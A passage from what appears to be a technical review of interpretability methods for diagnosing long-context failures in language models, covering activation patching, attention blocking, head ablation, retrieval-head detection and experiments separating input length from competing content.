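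A pair of inputs can explain a failure only if the model gets at least one of them wrong. If a superseded note makes the model wrongly answer 7130, the pair could be the failing text and a copy in which a neutral sentence of the same length replaces the note. The model should answer the copy correctly. Researchers can then patch values from the copy's run into the failing run and look for those that correct the answer.

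A long-context failure is defined by comparing the long input with a short extract that the model answers correctly, but this pair is hard to use for an intervention because the positions don't match. Position 150 may hold the number 4821 in the extract and filler in the long text. One could instead match positions by content and copy the vector at 4821 to wherever that number appears in the long text. Most of the filler would still have no counterpart, and a row of 200 attention weights can't replace a row of 100,000. Keys saved after RoPE would also have the wrong rotation.

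Even a successful patch would be hard to interpret, because the two runs differ in length, distance and the amount of competing text. Masking the filler while keeping every remaining token at its original position separates some of these differences. The last position exists in both inputs, but copying its vector from a late layer would restore the answer almost automatically, since that vector already contains the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda note that, in denoising in general, a value from a late layer reflects everything the clean run computed before it.

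### When two heads can do the same job

Suppose two heads in a model can each copy 4821 to the end. The logit difference is 6 if at least one of them does and 0 if neither does. In the corrupted input, a neutral sentence replaces the evidence, so neither head has the number to copy. The table compares this model with one that needs both heads.

| Test on one of the heads | Either is enough | Both are needed |
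| --- | --- | --- |
| Copy its clean output into the corrupted run | Rises from 0 to 6 | Stays at 0 |
| Copy its corrupted output into the clean run | Stays at 6 | Falls from 6 to 0 |

Ablating one head in the clean run gives the same results as the second row. If either head is enough on its own, ablation makes each one look irrelevant, while denoising makes each one look fully responsible. Leave-one-out had the same problem with the two contract sentences that state the same notice period.

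Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that noising and denoising measure different quantities in general. The noising effect equals the denoising effect plus an interaction term:

interaction = Y(clean) − Y(corrupted, head clean) − Y(clean, head corrupted) + Y(corrupted)

Y is the logit difference. In the table, the interaction is 6 − 6 − 6 + 0 = −6 when either head is enough and 6 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 6 when both are needed. On the John and Mary task, one name mover head has a denoising effect of 2.575, the largest of GPT-2 small's 144 heads. Its noising effect is only 0.294, which ranks twelfth.

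The gap shows that the head's effect depends on the rest of the model, but it doesn't show which part. Earlier work had labelled several heads as backups that take over when the name movers fail. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated the name movers and measured the backups' effects again. Three of the four backups that most resemble name movers had about the same effect as before, so they weren't compensating for the loss. Another backup head did compensate, with its effect rising from 0.05 to 0.31.

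The effect of ablating a group of heads can be even harder to predict. Ablating the 26 heads known to take part in the task lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. With the 26 ablated, the remaining heads raised the wrong name's logit relative to the correct one's, so ablating them too restored some of the difference.

The interaction shrinks as the two inputs become more alike. The two directions' rankings of heads had a correlation of 0.996 on a grammar task where the inputs differed by one word, but 0.15 on the John and Mary task in GPT-2 medium, where the corrupted sentence had three unrelated names. This favours narrow pairs such as 4821 and 9350. But a comparison between such similar inputs can miss heads that do the same thing on both. When the corrupted sentence only swapped the names, the top 26 heads in the noising ranking did not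 include four induction heads, which help detect a repeated name.

Models also compensate for damage, an effect researchers call self-repair. In an example from Rushing and Nanda, a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2 because later components make up the other 0.3. When they ablated individual heads in several models on ordinary text, they found self-repair in many of the later layers. It was usually incomplete, sometimes overcompensated, and varied greatly between tokens. The normalisation step accounted for perhaps 30% of it. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports a similar effect for whole attention layers, even in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training. Heimersheim and Nanda put the compensation in that study at about 70%.

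An ablation that changes little is weak evidence that a head did nothing, because other heads might replace it. Testing the head in both directions helps, as does ablating it together with those other heads.

### Blocking links between positions

Attention blocking (also called attention knockout) forbids chosen positions to read from others. If i is a reading position, j a source position and s the score between them before the softmax, then:

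s′ᵢⱼ = −∞ for the blocked pairs, and s′ᵢⱼ = sᵢⱼ for all others

The exponential of −∞ is zero, so the blocked position gets no weight. Researchers usually block the links in several neighbouring layers at once, because otherwise the same information could pass through the same link in the next layer.

Blocking attention to some tokens also increases the weight on the others, because the remaining weights still sum to 1. If blocking a distractor corrects an answer, the distractor may have supplied the wrong number, or it may only have taken attention from the evidence. Setting the distractor's weight to zero after the softmax, without rescaling the other weights, can separate these explanations, because it removes the distractor's contribution and leaves the evidence's small weight unchanged.

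The choice of examples determines what the experiment explains. *Direct or Mediated?* (2026), which studies models that process audio, blocks links mainly in examples that the model answers correctly, so its results show what success depends on. *Back to the Question* (2026), which studies images that distract a model, measures the share of failed examples that blocking fixes.

Khan, P and Shaik (2026), in *Deneb-Vritra*, provide a well-controlled example using their model Laya, which answers multiple-choice questions where each option has a name and a description. When the researchers moved the names onto the wrong descriptions, a fine-tuned version of Laya followed the name in 66.9% of 320 questions. The model scores each option at a marker token. Blocking the links from each marker to its option's name in layers 14 to 17 of 28 reduced this share to 16.2%, while accuracy with the original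 names stayed at 90%. Blocking the markers' links to the question, the other options or the text had no effect. The researchers chose the components using two sets of questions, and on two other sets the share still fell from 75.0% to 19.4%.

They also compared the results with attention weights, which correlated fairly well with the effect of blocking across layers (rank correlation 0.73) but not across heads (0.01). No single head changed the figure by more than 8.8 points. Another version of Laya, trained with randomised names, rarely followed the name. Blocking its links to the descriptions brought the figure back to 56–58%, so the training had outweighed the old route without removing it. The inputs had at most 249 tokens and Laya reads text in both directions, so these results offer lessons about method but not about long inputs.

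### Following a single path

Changing a head's output affects every later component that reads it. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) distinguishes this total effect from the direct effect of one component on another, which one measures by changing only the link between them. To test whether the later head in the river example relies on the early one, one needs to change what it receives from that head and nothing else. Path patching, as *Interpretability in the Wild* defines it, does this as follows:

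1. Run the model on the clean and the corrupted input and save what every head writes.
2. Run it on the clean input again with the early head's corrupted output, and hold all other heads at their clean values. Save what reaches the later head.
3. Run it on the clean input once more, give the later head the saved values, and measure the logit difference.

Freezing the other heads in step 2 blocks every path that passes through a third head. The feed-forward layers still recompute their outputs, so a path that runs through them counts as direct. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) skips the freezing and notes that its scores therefore don't establish direct communication between two heads.

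### Estimating many patches with one gradient

Patching every layer and position of a 100,000-token input separately in a 32-layer model takes 3.2 million runs, or about a year at ten seconds each. At the same speed, testing each of 1,024 heads at only the last position takes under three hours. Caching the keys and values from earlier positions makes this much faster, since a change at the last position can't affect them.

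Attribution patching replaces the separate runs with an estimate. For an internal value a:

estimated effect = (a_clean − a_corrupted) · ∂(logit difference)/∂a

The model runs once on each input, and one backward pass through the corrupted run gives the gradients for all components and positions. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend such approximations to speed up the search in large models.

Attribution patching, like gradient times input, assumes that the output changes linearly. Softmax makes this a poor assumption in the runs of interest here. Suppose a failing head gives the evidence a score 10 below what it would need for half of the attention. The attention weight is then about 0.00005, and its gradient with respect to the score is about the same. If a patch would raise the score by 15, attribution patching gives a new weight of about 0.0007, but the true weight would be 0.993. A component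 that could fix the failure would therefore look irrelevant. Recomputing the softmax exactly, and using the gradient only for the steps after it, avoids this error. The components with the highest estimated effects still need to be confirmed with real patches.

### Masking a query and removing an output

A researcher can disrupt how an attention head selects tokens, or remove its entire output. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026) use the first option in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, a study of retrieval in texts of 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. They replace the head's query at every position with a fixed average query before applying RoPE. This makes the head's attention roughly uniform but leaves its value and output matrices unchanged.

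Masking the query makes the head attend evenly to the whole text. If the head had given 4821 a weight of 0.9 in a text of 5,000 tokens, that weight would fall to about 0.0002, and the head's output would be close to the average of the whole text. Removing the output leaves nothing from the head. If part of that output is the same whatever the head reads, and later layers depend on that part, removing it would damage the model even if the head had no role in finding the number, while masking the query would not. If both interventions cause the same damage, the head probably matters because of where it attends.

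A fixed query can still match some keys better than others, so the attention may not be exactly uniform. A head that normally attends to the first token may continue to do so. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) avoids this by setting the attention weights directly, so that each position attends equally to all earlier ones.

Removing a head's output can also indirectly change where later heads attend, because they use that output to compute their queries and keys. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) excludes this effect with a second kind of ablation. It records all attention weights in a normal run, then zeroes the head's output while forcing later heads to use the recorded weights. Any remaining damage comes from losing the information that the head supplied.

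### A head ablation under audit

*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) began with an error in existing code for ablating heads. Each attention head in GPT-2 small produces 64 numbers. The attention block joins the numbers from its 12 heads and multiplies them by the output projection, which mixes them, before adding the result to the residual stream. The code zeroed 64 of the block's output numbers, each of which already contained contributions from all 12 heads. It therefore removed part of every head's contribution instead of the whole output of one head.

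To remove one attention head's contribution, the intervention should zero the head's output before the projection. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) explains that the block's output is a sum with one term per head, and that zeroing at this point removes exactly that head's term.

Huang compared the faulty and correct methods on a copying task, in which the model reads four words, then the first three again, and should supply the fourth. Across the 144 heads, the effects measured with the two methods had a correlation of 0.057. The methods' lists of the five most important heads had no heads in common.

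Huang measured the effect of interventions by the log-probability of the correct answer, which can change even when accuracy doesn't. GPT-2 small got 99.5% of the copying examples right, and a loss of confidence wouldn't lower that figure unless the top answer changed. In a second task, adding two numbers, it got 0.0% right, so accuracy couldn't fall any further.

The five strongest of 144 heads will always look strong on the examples used to choose them, so Huang selected the heads on 100 copying examples and measured their effects on 100 others. The controls were 1,000 random sets of five heads and 1,000 sets of other heads from the same layers as the chosen ones. The table shows the results alongside those for DistilGPT2, a smaller related model. Effects are in nats, the unit of the natural logarithm.

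| | GPT-2 small | DistilGPT2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correlation, faulty and correct ablation | 0.057 | 0.001 |
| Shared heads in the two top fives | 0 | 0 |
| Effect of the chosen heads on new examples | 0.412 | 0.586 |
| Effect of random heads | 0.029 | 0.080 |
| Effect of other heads in the same layers | 0.051 | 0.054 |
| Effect on copying minus effect on arithmetic | 0.139 | 0.492 |
| The same difference for random heads | 0.011 | 0.023 |

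An effect of 0.412 nats means the probability of the right word falls by about a third. None of the 1,000 control sets of either kind had as large an effect, so the chosen heads matter for the copying task.

It's much less clear that the chosen heads matter specifically for copying. Zeroing them in GPT-2 small hurt copying more than arithmetic, but random sets of heads showed at least as large a difference often enough to give a p-value of 0.078. In the one larger run Huang had committed to in advance, with 500 examples per task, the difference shrank to 0.056 nats (p = 0.274). The difference was convincing in DistilGPT2 (p = 0.001). Four of the five heads chosen in GPT-2 small are in the first two layers, where damage can easily spread to many tasks. Arithmetic is also a weak comparison because the model has no working arithmetic ability to damage. Huang used only zero ablation, so some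 of the effect could come from pushing the model off distribution.

### From correlation to mechanism

Huang ranks causal claims from weakest to strongest: correlation, decodability, an intervention effect, a specific causal contribution, and a mechanistic role. The claim about the GPT-2 heads reaches the third level, an intervention effect. Decodability means that a simple classifier can read information from an internal value, which doesn't show that the model uses it. In Laya, Khan and colleagues could decode an option's name at its marker from the first layer on, long before the layers where blocking the name changed the answer.

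In *Heads That Write, Not Just Point*, Park, Yu and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in models that answer questions about several images. They ranked heads by how reliably they attend to the right image, and again by how well a small trained network could identify that image from their output. Only 35 to 47 heads were in the top 100 of both rankings. Ablating these shared heads had the most consistent effect, while the effect of ablating heads from only one of the top-100 lists was harder to distinguish from that of ablating random heads.

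| Claim about a head in the river example | Controls it needs |
| --- | --- |
| Correlation: it gives the evidence less weight when the model is wrong | Right and wrong answers at the same length and depth |
| Decodability: a classifier can read 4821 from its output | New examples, and a classifier trained on shuffled labels |
| Intervention effect: changing its output changes the preference for 4821 | A check that only this head changes, a measure with room to move, new examples, and random heads from the same layers |
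| Specific contribution: it matters for finding the code in a long text | The same intervention on tasks the model can do, including the same question with only the relevant part |
| Mechanism: it finds the number by matching "river" and copies it to the end | Separate tests of what it reads and what it writes, path patching, and correct predictions about changed inputs |

Random heads are sometimes too weak a control. Gema and colleagues select heads that raise the logit of the correct answer, so removing those heads could lower that logit almost by definition. They therefore also ablate heads that contribute strongly to the same logit but draw their contribution from outside the evidence. This hardly harms retrieval, so the selection criterion alone is unlikely to explain the effect of removing the selected heads.

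For long-context failures, the most important comparison is with the relevant part of the input alone. A head that copies numbers will matter at 200 tokens and at 100,000, and ablating it will produce errors at both lengths. To connect the head with the failure, researchers have to show that it works on the short input but not on the long one, and that restoring its output on the long input, with the length and filler unchanged, brings back the right answer.

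## Which heads fetch information from far back, and do they fail when the model fails?

Researchers need to identify which heads fetch information before they can test whether those heads stop working on long inputs. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposed the test that most later work starts from, and called the heads found this way "retrieval heads".

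The test looks for copying. The model answers a question about a needle by writing the needle out, token by token. A head copies a token if the position with its largest attention weight lies inside the needle and holds the token that the model is writing:

retrieval score = needle tokens that the head copied / all tokens in the needle

A head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues averaged the score over about 600 tests per model, with inputs of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens. Between 45% and 73% of heads scored zero, depending on the model. About 3–6% scored above 0.1, the threshold for counting as a retrieval head.

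They then masked heads and ran new needle tests. Masking the 50 highest-scoring heads, about 5% of the total, brought every model's score below 50, while masking random heads lowered scores much less. Masking only some retrieval heads produced partial answers. In one test, the needle was that the best thing to do in San Francisco is eat a sandwich in Dolores Park. With some retrieval heads masked, the model's answer included the sandwich but not the park, and with all of them masked, its answer was the Golden Gate Bridge.

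Models seem to have these heads before any long-context training. Wu and colleagues compared base models with their later variants, including a Llama-2-7B whose context had been extended from 4,000 to 80,000 tokens, and found that the heads' scores correlated above 0.8.

### Finding heads that don't copy

The retrieval score works only when the answer repeats the words of the evidence. It usually doesn't help on NoLiMa, because a head may attend to "Semper Opera House" while the model is writing "Yuki". Gema and colleagues report that the best head scored 0.97 on an ordinary needle test and 0.03 on NoLiMa.

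Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, ignore the answer and look at how the question reads the text:

score of head h = (1/|q|) Σ_t Σ_j A_h(t → j)

Here t runs over the |q| tokens of the question, j runs over the tokens of the relevant passages, and A_h is the head's attention weight. The score is the share of the head's attention that goes from a question token to the relevant passages, averaged over the question tokens. They computed it on 70 realistic questions about long chat histories.

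In Llama-3.1-8B, only 8 of the top 32 query-focused heads were also among the top 32 copying heads. Pruning the 32 query-focused heads made the model fail almost completely on needle tests. Pruning the 32 copying heads did much less damage, even though researchers had used needle tests to find them. *DySCO* (2026), a method that adjusts attention while the model generates text, uses the query-focused heads because they carry over well between tasks.

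A head that attends to the right passage may have found it by matching words. *HeadMem* (2026) reports that its detected heads in Llama and Mistral behave like induction heads, which attend to what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. When a word in the question also occurred in the text, the Llama heads put 8.99% of that word's attention right after the match, compared with 0.38% for other heads. The detected heads missed evidence that shared no token with the question.

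### Scoring what a head writes

Both scores measure where a head reads. Gema and colleagues measure what it writes as well, with a method called Logit-Contribution Scoring (LOCOS). For each position j, they compute how much the head raises the logit of the correct answer token by reading there:

φⱼ = αⱼ × (u · wⱼ)

The head gives position j an attention weight of αⱼ, and wⱼ is the vector it would write if it gave that position all of its attention. The vector u is the direction in the residual stream that raises the answer's logit. If wⱼ is at right angles to u, position j's contribution to that logit through this head is zero, however large αⱼ is.

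In their illustration, two heads attend to "Eiffel Tower" when the answer is "Yuki". The first gives it a weight of 0.30 but writes nothing in the direction of "Yuki", so φ is about 0. The second gives it a weight of only 0.08 but contributes 1.3. LOCOS therefore ranks the second head above the first, the reverse of a ranking by attention.

Some heads push towards the answer wherever they read, perhaps because it is a common word. To remove this effect, LOCOS subtracts what an average stretch of other text contributes:

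score = Σ φⱼ over the evidence − m/(N − m) × Σ φⱼ over all other positions

The evidence has m tokens and the whole input has N. In another illustrative example, a needle of 12 tokens contributes 4.7 and the 2,988 filler tokens contribute 58.3 in total. The filler contributes only 0.23 for every 12 tokens, so the score is the difference, about 4.5. Without the adjustment for length, the head would appear to get most of its support from the filler. The final score is an average over answer tokens in trials that the model got right.

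Gema and colleagues tested the selection by masking the heads' queries and measuring ROUGE-L, the overlap between the model's output and the correct answer, on NoLiMa. Qwen3-8B scored 0.401 with no heads masked. Masking the top 50 LOCOS heads reduced this to 0.000, while masking the top 50 copying heads reduced it to 0.292. The model could still do arithmetic and recall facts from training about as well as before, so the masking had not impaired it across the board.

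Repeating the selection with the same contrast but only attention weights tests how much it matters to measure what the heads write. Masking the 50 heads chosen this way lowered Qwen3-8B's score to 0.148, so about half of LOCOS's improvement over the copying heads did not depend on that measurement. On two of the six models, the two selections did about equally well. On Gemma-3-27B, the attention-only selection did better. Masking its 20 heads lowered the score to 0.118, while masking 20 LOCOS heads lowered it only to 0.369.

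One possible reason is that LOCOS treats each head's output as if it reached the logits unchanged, although later layers can amplify, cancel or transform it. A learned correction for these layers closed much of the gap when many heads were masked. But its top-ranked heads were worse, so the reversal is still partly unexplained.

To answer the objection that LOCOS is circular, Gema and colleagues masked heads that support the answer from outside the evidence, which hardly harmed retrieval. They chose the 50 heads with the most negative scores. However, a head that reads the evidence and makes the answer less likely also gets a negative score, and masking it should help retrieval if anything. The better evidence against circularity is that masking the heads LOCOS selects preserved arithmetic, because masking heads that merely raised whichever answer was right would have harmed arithmetic too.

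Gema and colleagues also patched heads one at a time, from a run with the needle into a run without it. The ten heads with the largest effects included only two of the LOCOS top ten in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B. The two lists can differ because a head that helps only in combination with others has no effect when patched alone. So although removing the LOCOS heads together destroys retrieval, a particular head on the list may be dispensable.

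### Other lengths and tasks use other heads

Gema and colleagues selected the LOCOS heads on inputs of 1,000 to 5,000 tokens, so it matters whether a model uses the same heads at 100,000. In *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked this in six models that read both text and images. They took each head's query-focused score, subtracted the score it gets when the question is just "N/A", and kept the top 5% of heads. At 128,000 tokens, 71% of the heads for finding text were the same as at 8,000, as were 60% of the heads for finding images.

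The heads shared across context lengths seem to matter most. In Qwen3-VL-8B, masking the set found at 8,000 tokens left text retrieval at 9.1% and image retrieval at 0% on inputs of more than 100,000 tokens. Masking the set found at 128,000 tokens reduced both to 0% on short inputs. Still, the sets overlap only partially, which makes failures harder to study. If a head that fetched the evidence at 8,000 tokens is inactive at 128,000, it may have failed, or another head may be fetching the evidence instead.

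The heads identified also depend on the task. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* screened heads by ablation on one narrow task, copying a domain name or IP address out of a short record, and found one to nine per model. *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) describes "retrieval-transition" heads, which help to turn a result into words or options in the target language. When 25 of these heads were masked, a model correctly calculated −9 but couldn't find it among the answer options, and concluded that the right answer was missing. Masking the same number of ordinary retrieval heads didn't cause this error.

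A model can use different heads to answer the same question, depending on whether it reasons first. In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, models counted records scattered through about 10,000 tokens. When Qwen3-8B answered directly, a group of heads at the last position spread their attention over all the records at once. When it reasoned first, heads attended to one record after another as the model listed them. The paper calls the first pattern broad retrieval and the second targeted retrieval.

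Ablating 32 broad-retrieval heads changed the direct answer by 54.5% of the true count on average, compared with 4.0% for random heads from the same layers. In reasoning mode, ablating 128 targeted-retrieval heads raised the failure rate for the next record by 60 percentage points, compared with 10 for random heads. The effect on the final count is less clear, because ablating the targeted-retrieval heads raised the failure rate by 100 points, but ablating 128 random heads also raised it by 36.7.

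Listing records one by one also lets small errors build up. If each lookup fails independently with probability γ, the chance of getting all N records right is

(1 − γ)ᴺ

With 20 records, that is 67% if γ is 2% and 36% if γ is 5%. The paper offers this as a rough explanation of why counts become less accurate in long texts even with reasoning. If it is right, a slight loss of reliability in the retrieval heads could sharply lower the model's score.

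### Training on the difference that retrieval heads make

Ma and Okazaki (2026), in *From Interpretability to Performance*, use retrieval heads to produce training data. Their method, RetMask, has three steps:

1. Find the retrieval heads with the copying test and zero their outputs.
2. Give ordinary user requests to both the intact model and the damaged one.
3. Train the intact model to prefer its own responses to the damaged model's.

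For Llama-3.1-8B, this raised the average score on HELMET, a collection of long-context tasks, from 46.40 to 48.68 at 128,000 tokens. Using any weaker model to produce the worse responses would have given some of this gain. Masking random non-retrieval heads in step 1 gave 47.19, and taking the worse responses from a smaller model gave 47.53. On Qwen3-8B, the method raised the score from 44.73 to 45.62, but masking random heads raised it to 45.86. Ma and Okazaki think this is because Qwen3 spreads retrieval over more heads.

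The requests in the training data averaged only 64 tokens and the responses about 500. So the model improved at 128,000 tokens without this training including texts that long, which is evidence against the idea that only long training texts can help. The gains were largest on tasks such as citing sources, where Llama's score rose from 3.09 to 5.25. Its score for simple recall, already 95.13, hardly changed. Still, the training isn't confined to the retrieval heads, so better scores don't show that those heads caused the earlier failures.

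### Breaking retrieval and explaining a failure

There is good evidence that disabling these heads breaks retrieval. The effect appears with several methods of choosing and disabling the heads, on tasks that were not used to choose them.

| Study | Model and test | Intact | Chosen heads removed | Random heads removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *HeadMem* | Qwen2.5, needle-style retrieval | 71.5 | 44.1 | 64.2 |
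| Gema and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, questions that combine several paragraphs | 0.55 | 0.08 | Within 0.05 of intact |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-8B, long documents | 48.2 | 5.7 | 32.2 |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-8B, slides | 71.2 | 8.9 | 52.6 |

(The figure of 64.2 is the median of 23 random sets, all of which did less damage than the chosen heads. In the tests with documents and slides, part of the drop is general damage, since random heads also mattered.)

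The claim that models fail on long inputs because these heads stop working needs separate evidence. A head can be necessary for every correct answer and still work normally in most failures. Suppose the head that carries 4821 to the end works normally, but a later layer favours 7130. Ablating the head would also make the model fail, but the head didn't cause the original failure. Testing the claim requires examining the heads in failures that occur without intervention.

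Wu and colleagues also examined some failures of intact models. When a model invented an answer, its retrieval heads attended mostly to the first token, the usual attention sink. When it extracted the wrong information, the heads were active but attended to the wrong part of the text. These cases fit the claim, but describing them doesn't show that the heads caused the failures. A head also attends to the sink when its query matches nothing, which may result from an error in an earlier layer.

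For each of five small models, Liu chose the eight heads that attended most to the evidence when it appeared without filler, then measured the same heads on longer inputs. Their average attention on the evidence fell from between 0.51 and 0.77 in the short inputs to between 0.17 and 0.31 when the filler consisted of similar statements. Across 126,473 trials, the logarithm of this attention explained 35–58% of the variation in how much probability the correct answer lost.

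In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the answer's probability barely fell until attention on the evidence had dropped to about 0.35, and then it fell a lot. This suggests that the heads can lose some attention on the evidence and still fetch it, so a moderate drop in an attention map may be harmless. When the text contained no rival value for the river's code, the probability fell only slightly, and attention explained only 2–10% of the variation. This is a correlation, so something else could have caused both the drop in attention and the errors.

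Zhang and colleagues found some evidence to the contrary. They ranked passages by how much attention the query-focused heads gave them, on questions about chat histories of roughly 100,000 tokens. With Llama-3.1-8B, the ten highest-ranked passages included 91.8% of the relevant ones. The model did over 10% better when it answered from the selected passages alone than when it had the full text. So the heads were probably favouring the right passages in at least some of the failures on the full text. But a passage can rank first with very little attention if the rest is spread over thousands of others, so the heads may have favoured the right passages without passing on enough of their content.

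### When the heads read the wrong value

The most direct test comes from Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Changes*. They gave models a series of updates to the same fact, such as a user's preferred learning style, and asked for the latest one. Models often returned an old value. In Qwen2.5-7B, they compared 589 of these errors with 471 correct answers and measured, for each head at the answer position:

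old-value share = attention on old values / (attention on old values + attention on the current value)

Averaged over all heads and adjusted for prompt length, the share was 19.4 percentage points higher in the errors. In Llama-3.1-8B the difference was only 1.2 points, with a confidence interval that included zero. The Llama result doesn't support a general rule, but its retrieval heads may still have behaved differently in the errors, because an average over all heads can hide a change in a few of them.

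Both models still represented the current value at the end of the text when they gave a different answer. A simple classifier that read the final layer at the answer position gave that value an average probability of 84.8% in Qwen's errors and 82.2% in Llama's, compared with 3–6% when the researchers shuffled the labels.

Guo and colleagues then patched 120 failing Qwen runs. For each prompt, they built a counterpart that the model answered correctly. It had the same values in the same places, but the earlier updates belonged to other variables, so they no longer competed with the current value. Copying the keys of the old values from the successful run into the failing one restored 49.2% of the gap between the logits of the current and old values. Copying the key of the current value made the result worse by 21.3%. The error therefore depended more on the old values attracting attention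 than on any weakness in the current value's key.

Pythia-160M, a much smaller model, makes the same kind of error, and all 144 of its heads could be tested. The table shows averages for two heads with large effects. The last two columns show how strongly the current value's vector, once read, favours the correct token over the old ones.

| Head | Attention on current value: correct answers | Errors | What it writes from there: correct answers | Errors |
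| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Layer 8, head 10 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Layer 8, head 2 | 0.57 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.18 |

When the model made errors, the heads read the current value less, but what they would write after reading it hardly changed. Removing the heads that promote old values corrected 38.4% of the errors in new examples, while removing random heads from the same layers corrected 8.7%.

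Here the model failed although its heads still worked, because they attended to the wrong place and passed on the information there. Ablation imitates this kind of failure poorly, since an ablated head supplies nothing, or an average of the whole text. It may better imitate cases like those in which Wu and colleagues saw heads attending to the first token.

Guo and colleagues also corrected most old-value errors in Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma models by redirecting attention to the current value, while preserving nearly all correct answers. The intervention worked in Llama even though Llama's errors showed no clear shift in average attention. Evidently, increasing attention to the current value can correct an answer whether or not too little attention caused the error.

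The effect of an intervention also depends on when the question is asked. In Pythia, replacing the key of the latest update with one from a successful run corrected 92.8% of failures when the question followed immediately. When the rest of the conversation came first, including another mention of the old value, the same change corrected only 8.7%. A head's behaviour just after the evidence is therefore a poor predictor of what happens thousands of tokens later.

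These errors come from conflicting values, and most of the prompts were far shorter than 100,000 tokens. Most of the heads involved were not standard retrieval heads. In Qwen2.5-7B, only two of the eight heads that best followed the latest value were among the top 16 by a version of the copying test, and the two rankings were almost uncorrelated across all heads (−0.021). A study that checked only the standard retrieval heads would have missed most of the heads that distinguish a new value from an old one.

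## Do long inputs fail because of their length or because of what competes for attention?

In the Qwen errors that Guo and colleagues traced, outdated values drew attention away from the current one. Most of the text in a long input is filler unrelated to the question, but softmax gives every token some weight, and 100,000 small weights can add up. Filler might therefore cause failures through its amount alone, or it might be harmless unless some of it resembles the evidence.

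Both possibilities follow from the same formula. Suppose that, for one head, the evidence scores m higher than each of N filler tokens. Its attention weight is then

a = 1 / (1 + N × e⁻ᵐ)

A rival that scores as high as the evidence adds another 1 to the denominator.

| Margin m | Filler tokens N | Weight on the evidence | With one equal rival |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 1,000 | 0.75 | 0.43 |
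| 8 | 32,000 | 0.085 | 0.079 |
| 14 | 32,000 | 0.97 | 0.49 |
| 14 | 1,000,000 | 0.55 | 0.35 |

If the relevant token's attention logit is 8 higher than each filler token's, a competing token that scores as high as the relevant one takes as much attention weight as about 3,000 filler tokens, and at a margin of 14 it takes as much as 1.2 million. The dispute about length is therefore largely about how big these margins are in real models.

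For the evidence to keep the same attention weight in a longer text, its attention score needs a larger margin over the filler's. With 32 times as much filler, the margin has to rise by the natural logarithm of 32, about 3.5. *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (2025) proves that, in the worst case, retrieval requires a margin that grows with the logarithm of the length, and argues that this is hard to achieve with fixed parameters.

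### Hiding the filler

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du and colleagues tried to remove competition for attention. They took short problems, put the facts at the start and the question at the end, and inserted up to 30,000 tokens in between. In separate runs, they checked whether the model could recite the problem word for word. With 30,000 tokens of essays as filler, Llama-3.1-8B could recite 970 of 1,000 exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, but its accuracy in answering them fell by 24.2%.

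The recitation test is weaker evidence than it seems because asking the model to recite the problem directs it to the problem. The model may attend to the problem much less when asked only for the answer. Mistral-7B's accuracy on maths word problems was 35.5% with 26,250 tokens of essays in the prompt. Accuracy was 66.7% when the model first recited the problem and then solved it in a fresh prompt without the essays. Reciting first is useful in practice, but the improvement doesn't show whether the model had failed to attend to the facts or failed to reason about them.

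Du and colleagues then hid the filler with an attention mask. The model could attend only to the facts and the question, as in the short version, but these kept their positions from the long version. With 30,000 hidden tokens, Llama still lost 21.1 points on MMLU, 19.6 on maths word problems and 50 on adding up three numbers from a list. Mistral lost between 7.9 and 34 points on the same tasks and a coding test. Since nothing was left to compete with the facts for attention, they conclude that length alone lowers accuracy.

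### Leaving the filler visible

Liu reproduced the drop in MMLU scores in two other models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, which lost 11 to 18 points with 30,000 masked tokens. The measurement is therefore reproducible, but it may not measure the effect of length.

Masking the filler has the same effect as deleting it and leaving a jump in the position numbers. A problem of 200 tokens might occupy positions 1 to 150 and then 30,151 to 30,200. In training, tokens that are 30,000 positions apart have unmasked text between them. With the filler masked, a head that normally attends to the previous sentence has nothing to attend to just before the question begins. The accuracy loss could come from this gap, because masking is another intervention that puts a model in conditions absent from its training.

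To test this, Liu built four versions of each river-code problem, all with the same evidence and question. One had no filler. The other three were equally long and differed only in what surrounded the evidence: neutral text (random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence), the same neutral text but masked, or statements in the same form as the evidence. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-1.5B at 32,000 tokens. The middle columns use only random numbers as the neutral text, but the accuracies cover all three kinds of neutral text.

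| Around the evidence | Median loss, nats | Probability of the right answer, relative to no filler | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral text, visible | 0.004 | 99.6% | 96–99% |
| Neutral text, masked | 1.20 | 30% | 48–54% |
| Competing statements | 4.76 | 0.9% | 11–21% (8,000 to 32,000 tokens) |

In this task, neutral filler text did not lower performance when it was visible, but masking it lowered performance by 46 points. The size of the harm depends on the model, since Qwen2.5-0.5B lost only 0.1 to 0.4 nats from masking.

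On MMLU, Liu tested visible neutral text only up to 4,096 tokens. At that length, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 57.5%, compared with 59.1% without filler and 53.9% with the filler masked. There is no visible-text result at 30,000 tokens, so the larger losses with 30,000 masked tokens could come from the gap in positions, from length, or from both.

### Competition or contradiction?

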